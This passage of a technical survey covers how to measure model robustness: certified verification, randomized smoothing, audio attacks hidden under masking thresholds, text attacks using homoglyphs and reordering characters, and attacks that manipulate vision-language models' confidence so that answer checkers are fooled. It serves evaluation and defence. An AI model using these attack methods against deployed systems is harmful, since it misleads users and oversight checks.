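At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35.49%, less than half of the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' model kept under AutoAttack. Better proofs could close at most 1.3 points of this gap, because α,β-CROWN, running for up to 1,000 seconds per picture, left only 1.34% of the test set undecided on the certified network. That network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%. The other 37 points separate two very different networks. The certified network gets only 57% of unaltered pictures right, because certified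 training gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy to make the bounds tight. Bartoldson and colleagues' model gets 93.68% of them right, but its 73.71% under attack has not been proven.

At 2/255, the verifier's limits matter more. A wider version of the network in the table has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier could not decide 14.33% of the pictures, so the network's robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The narrower network's robust accuracy cannot exceed 72.62%, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

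Certified accuracy also depends on how thorough the verification is. The original MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 51.35% at 2/255 with incomplete verification and 63.24% with complete verification. But complete verification is slow, taking 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for this perturbation budget, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

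Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Plain interval training, the oldest of the methods Kaulen and colleagues compared, reached 35.35% when they tuned it. They also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test set. When they chose the settings on separate pictures, the results were consistently worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. The certificates are still valid for the pictures they cover, but the published percentages overstate the results to expect on new pictures.

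### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The Lipschitz bound, which is the margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can change, also gives a certificate. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives an upper limit on this rate for the whole network, but it is usually far higher than the true rate. If each of 32 layers can stretch distances by up to 10%, the product is about 21, even if the network never stretches any distance that much.

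*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks from operations that never increase an ℓ2 distance, mainly orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. The product then stays at 1, and the margin gives a certificate without a search. This approach works on networks far larger than those in VNN-COMP. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 512 million parameters, trained with extra synthetic images, had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

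These radii are small for large pictures. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, alters each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it works at any size for which someone can afford to run the network many times. It certifies a new classifier, which answers with the class that the original network gives most often when random noise is added to the picture. In the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, certification takes four steps:

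1. Choose σ, the standard deviation of the noise, and make noisy copies of the picture by adding independent Gaussian noise to every value.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many are A. From the count, compute a lower limit p for the true probability of A, at 99.9% confidence. Reusing the copies that selected A would bias p upward.
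4. If p is above 0.5, answer A and certify the ℓ2 radius

   R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

   where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Otherwise, abstain.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. The probability of A falls fastest if a flat boundary separates A from the other classes and the cloud moves straight towards it. In that case, the probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = R.

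With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. An attacker who moves the picture by 0.5 cannot lower the probability of A below about 91%, so A still wins the vote.

An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers changing any single value from black to full brightness, but it gives much less protection against changes to every value at once. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, an ℓ∞ change of ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to 388ε, so the certificate covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.76/255, less than one brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the same radius covers changes up to about 5.4/255. Certifying the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 with p = 0.99 would require a σ of about 2.6, a noise standard deviation more than twice the full brightness range.

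The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If all 100,000 copies are classified as A, the lower limit p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, all classified as A, the radius would be 2.5σ. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 pictures could produce about ten false certificates.

Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 128 brightness steps, and the network has to recognise the object through it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes the result as a steep trade-off, in which the method certifies only small attacks and still loses accuracy on ordinary pictures. The paper builds on earlier work that uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Errors in the removal matter more as the noise grows. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*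 (2025) trains the classifier to handle these errors, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST digits at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

### The share of perturbations that cause failure

Smoothing estimates how often noise changes a network's answer and turns the estimate into a guarantee about the vote. Probabilistic robustness uses such a frequency directly. An evaluator draws random perturbations from the perturbation set and measures the share that make the model wrong. The picture passes if that share is at most a chosen tolerance, ρ. Robey and colleagues proposed training for this property in 2022, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents it as a balance between average-case and worst-case performance.

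The two-neuron network shows that a picture can pass this test without being stable. With a budget of two steps, the perturbation δ₁ = 2, δ₂ = −2 gives a margin of −0.2, so the picture is not stable. But the harmful perturbations fill only a small corner of the set, and a uniformly random perturbation lands there 0.75% of the time, so the picture passes at a tolerance of 1%. There is a 47% chance that a hundred random draws would all miss that corner.

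The estimate needs a confidence bound, because the share of failures may be above zero even if no failures are found. If none of n independent draws causes a failure, the share is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, or roughly 3/n. Showing that it is at most 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 draws without a failure. If five out of 1,000 draws fail, the upper limit is about 1.05%, about twice the observed rate. These limits apply to one picture at a time. To show with 95% confidence that the share is at most 0.1% for every one of 10,000 pictures, each picture needs about 12,200 draws without a failure. The number of draws needed does not depend on the size of the network or the picture.

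Some tools in VNN-COMP also use sampling. Two of them, NNV and n2v, include conformal prediction, which uses sampled inputs to find a range that contains the output with a stated probability. Another, SobolBox, samples the inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and answers "stable" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 tasks about image generators, SobolBox gave two incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues do not list probabilistic results separately from proofs, so a tool's count of "verified" tasks may include some it has not proved.

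### When the share is the right measure

The argument for probabilistic robustness is that few real inputs are worst cases. Sensor noise is not chosen to do the most harm, and a model that fails on one perturbation in a trillion may be adequate where nobody is attacking it. Robust accuracy scores that model the same as one that fails on half of all perturbations. Measuring the share of perturbations that cause failure distinguishes the two, and evaluators can do this even for models that no verifier can handle.

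A model that fails on only a small share of perturbations still has little protection against an attacker, who needs just one harmful perturbation and can use gradients to help find it. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, random noise almost never changed the answer, but the worst-case perturbation always did. Nearly any network scores well on this measure if the perturbations are uniform noise over thousands of pixels.

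The result also depends on the distribution of perturbations the evaluator chooses. Uniform draws from an ℓ∞ set are convenient, but no camera produces noise like that, and blur or glare affects neighbouring pixels together. For a claim about a particular sensor, the evaluator should draw from noise measured on that sensor. The tolerated failure rate should depend on how often the system runs. At a million pictures a day, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand daily errors without any attacker.

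## Sound, text and models that answer in words

Stability has the same definition outside image classification, but several steps of the evaluation change. For sound, the limit on the perturbation has to be based on what people can hear. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. When a model answers in sentences, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether two answers differ.

### Sound and the masking threshold

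A digital recording is a list of numbers, 16,000 per second in the speech collection LibriSpeech, so an attacker can shift each number slightly, as with pixels. An ℓ∞ limit works badly for sound because it allows the same faint hiss during a loud word, where nobody would notice it, and in the pause afterwards, where it is easy to hear.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced the norm with a model of hearing. They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and use a Fourier transform to find the strength s(k) of each frequency k in a window. The level in decibels is

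p(k) = 10 log₁₀ |s(k)/N|²,

where N is the number of samples in the window. On this scale, an extra 20 decibels means ten times the amplitude. Qin and colleagues then shift the scale so that the strongest frequency in the window sits at 96 decibels, and shift the perturbation's levels by the same amount.

A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called auditory masking. The attack turns this into a limit for each frequency:

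1. Find the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are the strongest sound within a narrow band around them.
2. Estimate how far each masker's effect spreads to lower and higher frequencies.
3. Combine these curves with the threshold in quiet, the softest level that people can hear at each frequency.

Listeners should not hear a perturbation that stays below the recording's masking threshold at every frequency. If the strongest frequency in the recording is at 96 decibels, a component of the perturbation with a hundredth of that amplitude is 40 decibels weaker, at 56. It is inaudible close to a strong vowel tone, where the threshold might be 60, but plainly audible at a frequency where the threshold is 25.

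The attack first finds a small ℓ∞ perturbation that makes the speech recogniser output a chosen sentence. It then drops the ℓ∞ limit and penalises every frequency at which the perturbation exceeds the threshold. Unlike a strict limit, a penalty can leave some excess, so an evaluator who wants to use the threshold as a bound should measure the excess in the finished recordings. With full access to the Lingvo recogniser, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings.

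### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who failed check questions. Each participant made 20 comparisons in one of three experiments, wearing headphones and replaying the recordings as often as they liked. The table compares the new attack with an earlier one by Carlini and Wagner, which used an ℓ∞ limit.

| Question | Unaltered recording | ℓ∞ attack | Masking attack |
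|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% expected from guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Listeners who hear only one recording find the masked perturbation very hard to detect (d′ of about 0.14). The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but that alone does not show that the recordings sound equally clean. With the original available, people chose correctly 66% of the time (d′ of about 0.6). These results support the claim that the perturbation goes unnoticed by a listener without the original, but not that the perturbed recording is indistinguishable from the original.

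It also applies only to recordings fed straight into the recogniser. When Qin and colleagues simulated playing them aloud in a room, the masked perturbations never worked. A version built to survive echoes succeeded about half the time, but participants heard noise in 83% of those recordings, compared with 6% of the unaltered ones. The 6% is much lower than the 19% in the first test, probably because people doubt clean examples less when the altered ones are obvious, as in the SCOOTER experiments.

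In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) accounted for masking and room echoes while generating the perturbation, rather than in a later stage. Listeners rated the results better, but the attack's word error rate rose.

Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, is the number of words the system replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Lingvo had a word error rate of only 4.47% on the unaltered recordings, but it got just 58.6% of sentences entirely right. An evaluator therefore has to say whether one wrong word counts as a failure. Both measures ignore meaning, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the".

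### Text that looks the same

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, because there is nothing between the letters "a" and "b". An evaluator can slightly shift the numbers that a model converts text into, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any text a person could type. Evaluators therefore perturb text with discrete edits and set the budget as a number of edits. A "small" edit can mean one that keeps the text looking the same or one that keeps its meaning, and most edits do at most one of these.

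| Change | Looks the same? | Means the same? | What the budget counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or look-alike characters | Yes, in suitable fonts | Yes | Injections |
| Typing errors | No | Usually | Characters or words changed |
| Synonyms | No | Often not | Words replaced |
| Paraphrases | No | Usually, after checking | Paraphrases tried |

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploit the difference between the characters that a computer stores and the text that it displays. They use four kinds of edit:

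- Invisible characters, such as a space of zero width, take up no room on the screen.
- Homoglyphs are different characters that look alike. Replacing a Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter made Google Translate produce the Russian for "father".
- Reorderings use control characters meant for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic. A sentence displayed as "Send money to account 1234" can contain the stored digits 4321, and the French translation then names account 4321.
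- Deletions add a character followed by a backspace, which removes it from the display but not from the model's input.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, with up to five injections. Their search used only the models' outputs. One injection could noticeably reduce performance, and three were enough to make most of the models useless. One detector's toxicity score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. An injection is a rough measure of change, because a homoglyph replaces one character while a reordering adds ten.

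The perceptual check is simpler for text than for images or sound. If a program displays both versions with exactly the same pixels, no reader can tell them apart, so no human study is needed. But the result holds only for that program and font. Some fonts show a box for a character they lack, and many homoglyphs only resemble the characters they replace. Deletions also rarely survive copying and pasting, so the attacker usually has to send the text directly to the model.

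A system can remove or convert suspicious characters before its model reads them, as Boucher and colleagues recommend. The evaluator should then attack the whole system, including this filter. Newer language models also recognise many look-alike characters without a filter. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models can often work out the intended character, but that most of them did not recognise one readable variant of the digit 7.

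### Text that means the same

Typing errors are visible, but readers usually understand the text anyway. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes on standard question sets. They counted a change as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to find it. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the riskiest ones. In total, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

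For each model, Romanou and colleagues found the change to words or spacing that lowered accuracy most on each of six multiple-choice tests, then averaged the losses. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points of accuracy and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3. When the questions were paraphrased, they lost 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. The study applied the same kind of change to every question and did not search for the worst edit to each one, so these results are little guide to how much accuracy the models would lose to an attacker. The paraphrases may also have been a gentle test, because a language model wrote them and may have made the questions easier by standardising their wording.

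Attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms often change the meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label film and service reviews as positive or negative, including reviews that nine such attacks had altered to fool a classifier. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered reviews but 71.9% of altered ones. For two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than guessing. Participants also recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered.

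People disagreed with the original label on 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore did not cause all of the disagreement, but the 17-point gap is large. When an attack changes the label people give a review, a classifier that changes its answer may be right.

Word-substitution attacks can change a sentence's meaning, partly because of how they choose replacements. Some use a language model to find words that fit the sentence, and "terrible" fits in most places where "wonderful" does. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that only a tiny fraction of the words in lists made this way are real synonyms. Attacks that take synonyms from dictionaries ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the replacements preserved the meaning. Morris,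 Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that 38% of the perturbations from two leading attacks introduced grammatical errors. They also had to raise the minimum automatic similarity score considerably before it matched people's judgements of whether the meaning was preserved.

### Worst-case results over paraphrases

Filtering can make paraphrases of whole questions more reliable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write several versions of each question and discarded near-copies. They kept a version only if a language model judged that it asked for the same information and a second program found that each wording implied the other. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the question set.

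Average accuracy hides much of the instability that paraphrases reveal, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across the wordings. But the majority result differed from the original one for 13.9% of the questions, and at least two wordings led to different results (correct, incorrect or not attempted) for 29.7%.

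The closest equivalent of robust accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording tested. Like the result of an attack, it is an upper bound, because another paraphrase could still make the model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly counts the questions on which at least one of five paraphrases makes the model fail.

Worst-case measures are sensitive to paraphrases that slightly change a question's meaning. If 5% of paraphrases do this and each question has five, about 23% of questions have at least one. Some of these leave the correct answer unchanged, and Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks. Still, an evaluator should have people read the paraphrases that caused failures.

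*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses a lighter check, suitable when paraphrasing is not the main subject of a study. One language model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others independently judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task. The researchers read 50 rewrites and found no changes of meaning, which is compatible with up to about 6% of rewrites changing the meaning. They detected no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models on 262 matched prompts, but note that other rewordings could still have an effect.

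### When an answer in words has changed

A model that takes a picture as input and answers in words has no fixed list of classes, so a success rate, such as the one Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra, depends on the rule for comparing answers.

Exact match counts any difference between two answers as a change. This suits short answers such as "yes" or "14", but a long answer can change its wording without changing its meaning. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models while trying to keep answers of about 90 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly the same. Only about 3% of the steps in their search kept the answer identical. An exact-match test on long answers would therefore show very low stability, even if many of the changes were trivial.

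Alternatively, a person or another model can judge whether the meaning has changed. The judge should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which came from the altered picture, and people should check a sample of an automatic judge's decisions. The evaluator also has to choose whether to judge meaning or correctness. If a model wrongly answers "cat" for a dog and then "horse", the meaning has changed but both answers are wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used an automatic judge of correctness that agreed with people on 99% of 300 answers. In all three disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted. This is good evidence that it can assess the correctness of short answers, but it doesn't show how well the judge would detect changes of meaning.

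### Separating the perturbation from chance

Language models usually pick each word at random according to computed probabilities, so the same picture and question can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "dog" 80% of the time and "wolf" 20% of the time for a clean picture, and a perturbation changes these rates to 60% and 40%. One run on each picture gives different answers 44% of the time. But two runs on the clean picture differ 32% of the time, so most of these differences would occur without any perturbation.

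The remedy is to run the model on both pictures many times and compare how often each answer appears. At the rates above, with 100 runs per picture, the drop is 20 points with a 95% interval of about 8 to 32. With ten runs per picture, the interval is −19 to 59, which is consistent with no effect. If the test set contains many pictures, the evaluator should calculate the drop for each picture and then the uncertainty across pictures, because repeated runs on one picture don't show how the model behaves on the others.

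Searching for a perturbation adds another source of error. If a model makes a mistake in 5% of runs by chance, trying 50 perturbations that have no effect still gives a 92% chance of at least one mistake. The evaluator should therefore retest the chosen perturbation, unchanged, in new runs. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size shows how much of the effect any small change would have caused.

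Another option is to remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word, as Faghih and colleagues did. However, users may see sampled answers, so the test settings should match those of the deployed system. Repeated runs can also still differ. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that, for three of their four models, rounding differences led the same attack to a different perturbation when they repeated it, although the scores stayed stable.

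Romanou and colleagues split the variation in correctness into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from different results on versions of the same question. The second part made up more than a quarter of the variation for commercial models. They ran each version only once, and a model that guesses at random would also get different results on versions of the same question, even if wording had no effect. They therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

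### Confidence can change while the answer stays the same

Some systems accept a model's answer only if its confidence is high and otherwise pass the question to a person. A perturbation can harm these systems by changing the model's confidence, even if the answer stays the same. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using three sets of questions about pictures. The attack had full access to each model and had to leave the answer identical, character for character. It lowered the models' confidence in correct answers and raised their confidence in wrong ones.

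Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 and used 8/255 for the main results. At that budget, the mean LPIPS was 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels from a picture and resizing it. The largest value for any picture was 0.385. They do not claim that the changes are invisible, and some are visible on close inspection.

They measured confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. For each, they calculated AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. Before the attack, the median AUROC over the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. Under attack, the median was 0.09 or lower in every case, and 83 of the 84 individual results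 were below 0.5. Yet 11,959 of the 12,000 answers in the main test were unchanged, so comparing only the answers would have missed nearly all of the attack's effect.

Small changes in confidence can bring AUROC close to zero. If every correct answer scores 0.70 and every wrong one 0.65, lowering the correct scores and raising the wrong ones by 0.03 reverses the ranking completely. The attacker in the main test also knew which answers were correct, which a real attacker often would not. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, the attack still lowered AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures on which Khanmohammadi and colleagues could test it fairly.

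The change in confidence also did not depend entirely on large shifts in the probabilities of other possible words. With a limit on how far the model's word probabilities could move at each position, an average of 62% of the effect on one confidence measure remained. For three of the models, the limit still allowed shifts 22 to 68 times as large as the shift caused by changing pixels by a single brightness step. For the fourth, Gemma, random answers under the limit varied no more than they did for the clean picture, and 83–93% of the effect remained.

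The practical damage depends on the rule for accepting answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures. In the worst case, the attack raised 84.8% of the rejected wrong answers above that threshold. A separate model that checked the answers helped only while the attacker had no access to it. Its average AUROC was 0.66 on clean pictures, 0.57 under an attack aimed at the answering model, and 0.29 when the attacker could also compute gradients through the checker.

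These results apply to an attacker who has the model's weights and computes a new perturbation for each picture, since the perturbations did not transfer well between models. Saving the altered pictures as JPEG files at quality 50 also removed between a quarter and two-thirds of the range over which the attack could change the model's confidence.

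## What the score says about natural shift and new operating environments

A natural distribution shift is a change in the data that no attacker caused, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or a car drives into fog. Robust accuracy does not measure how well a model copes with such changes, and its usefulness as a predictor depends on the kind of shift. Models trained to resist attacks tend to do better than standard models on noisy pictures, usually do no better on newly collected photographs, and sometimes do much worse in fog.

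### How natural shift differs from a bounded perturbation

Let p be the distribution that the training pictures and the ordinary test pictures come from, and q the distribution where the model will work. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, call these the source and target distributions. There is a shift if p and q differ. The score to measure is then

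accuracy under shift = the probability, for (x, y) from q, that f(x) = y.

Robust accuracy tests a model on the worst permitted perturbation of each picture from p. Accuracy under shift is a plain average with no attacker and no ε. There is usually no δ to measure either, because the new pictures, such as scans from a new hospital, are not altered versions of earlier ones.

Even when a naturally changed image has an original to compare it with, the change is often far outside the budget. If a cloud makes a scene 20% darker, a pixel value of 200 falls to 160. That is a change of 40 steps, five times what a budget of 8/255 allows, so a certificate for the sunny picture at that budget does not cover the cloudy one.

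A model's robust accuracy does not limit its accuracy in new environments, or vice versa. A model can have a robust accuracy of zero and still be accurate at every new hospital. It can also withstand every change of 8/255 but fail on images from a new scanner.

Jeon and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the target can differ from the source:

- In a spurious correlation, the label goes together with some other attribute in the training data but not in the target. If every square in the training pictures is red, a model may learn to recognise red.
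- In low data drift, some attribute values are rare in training but common in the target.
- In an unseen data shift, the target contains values that never occurred in training.

Real data often combine different kinds of shift. In iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the test pictures come from new camera locations, and some animals appear far more often than others.

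### Effective robustness

The obvious way to compare two models is by their accuracy on the shifted test set. But models that are more accurate on ordinary pictures tend to be more accurate on shifted ones too, so this comparison mostly rewards ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, remove that advantage by asking how far a model exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness:

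ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy).

The function β gives the expected accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues estimate it by testing many ordinary models on both test sets and fitting a straight line to the log-odds of their accuracies. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4.

Suppose the line shows that a shift reduces the odds of ordinary models to 7/12 of their original value. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy should then have odds of 4 × 7/12 = 2.33 under the shift, an accuracy of 70%. A model with 90% should reach 84%. Taori and colleagues give an example of two models without stating a baseline, and this one completes it:

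| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 84% | −8 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it loses far more than an ordinary model of its quality would.

A training method can have a positive ρ without being useful. Suppose a method lowers a model's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 60% and its accuracy under shift from 70% to 52%. The expected accuracy under shift for a model with 60% ordinary accuracy is 46.7%, so effective robustness is +5.3 points, even though the model now does worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ, which is the accuracy under shift with the method minus the accuracy under shift without it. Here, τ is −18 points. A useful method should improve both measures.

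The value of ρ also depends on which models set the baseline, so a report should name those models. A straight line does not fit the results on every test set. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A test set built from one model's mistakes can therefore make later models look as if they had overcome a difficult shift.

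### How well ℓp robustness predicts natural shift

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and used 78 ordinary models to fit the baselines. Their natural test sets contain only unmodified pictures. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows household objects in people's homes, often from unusual angles. The synthetic conditions included PGD attacks and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated snow.

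Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). Effective robustness under attack was a poor predictor. Among the models with special training or extra data, its correlation with effective robustness was −0.05 on ImageNetV2 and 0.24 on the corruptions, the latter accounting for about 6% of the variation. The attacks were small, up to 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, so this is not a direct test of scores at the customary 4/255. But a model has to withstand smaller changes before it can withstand larger ones, so a strong link at 4/255 would be surprising.

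The result differs for two test sets of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people. A model's score depends on the worst frame in each group, so the test resembles an attack. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50 models, so adversarial training did not help them in practice.

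ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, is a clearer exception. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. A plausible reason is that a painting keeps an object's shape but changes the fine texture, which robust models rely on less. ℓp robustness can therefore transfer to some shifts, but it did not transfer to new photographs of the same kind of object, which is the shift most systems face first.

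Training on much larger and more varied image datasets helped more consistently, but only slightly. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Quantity alone was not enough, since one model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### What studies of pretrained models add

Most image systems are now built by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that someone else has trained on a large collection and training it further for a new task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked adversarial robustness and accuracy under shift during this process. They fine-tuned 231 models from a vision transformer trained on 14 million images, and compared seven methods.

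On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps for several of the methods. Robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%. DomainNet shows the same kinds of object in styles such as photographs and sketches. Li and colleagues trained on one style and tested on the others. Accuracy in the new styles stayed close to ordinary accuracy and did not decline this way.

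This evidence is useful because it does not depend on comparing models with different designs. As fine-tuning continued, one kind of robustness fell while the other did not. However, the two kinds were measured on different datasets, and the transformer was small by current standards.

Jeon and colleagues tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target data, training more than 100,000 models. Several shifts at once usually hurt performance more than one, though when a very hard shift was combined with easy ones, the hard shift tended to determine the overall difficulty. Simple changes to the training pictures, such as random crops and colour changes, worked best overall. The study also tested six pretrained models without fine-tuning, including CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o. They did well on simple datasets, even with shifts, but much worse on complex real-world ones. These models date from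 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how much accuracy current models would lose.

Jeon and colleagues did not measure ℓp robustness. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports 7,200 robustness measurements on fine-tuned models, but all the perturbations are synthetic. It justifies this by citing a 2021 study in which Laugros and colleagues found that synthetic and natural robustness correlated much more strongly once the synthetic tests were varied enough. That finding supports using many kinds of corruption, but it does not show that a score from a single ℓ∞ attack predicts natural robustness.

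If a very large model learned from billions of pictures from the web, the evaluator may not know the source distribution p, and the training data may have included pictures much like the "new" ones. A good result then does not show that the model can handle conditions it has never seen, though it is still good news for the user.

### Why errors in noise imply nearby errors

Random noise is the change for which the link with adversarial robustness is closest, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, derive it. Suppose the decision boundary near a picture is flat and a share μ of noisy copies cross it, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The ℓ2 distance from the original picture to the boundary is then

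d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

The same relation gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. So even if a model is right on 99% of the noisy copies, its nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is.

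Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. Adversarial training increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the model could tolerate. Training on noisy pictures also increased both, with a larger effect on noise tolerance.

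For noisy pictures, a theorem that holds for any model explains part of the link. If a model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, at least half of all the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Most noisy copies can therefore be far from an error only if the model gets very few of them wrong.

A noise test still cannot replace an attack. In one ImageNet example, an image of a panda was misclassified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time under noise with σ = 0.08. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong class at 0.024.

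Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check proposed defences. They tested several that had only hidden their gradients, including ones based on JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check takes little compute and requires no attack, but it can mislead. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues withstands most ℓ∞ attacks, yet in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. It appears to have learned to round pixels to black or white, which removes changes below a fixed size, but noise of this strength moves about a third of the values by more than the attack budget of 0.3.

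### Results by type of corruption

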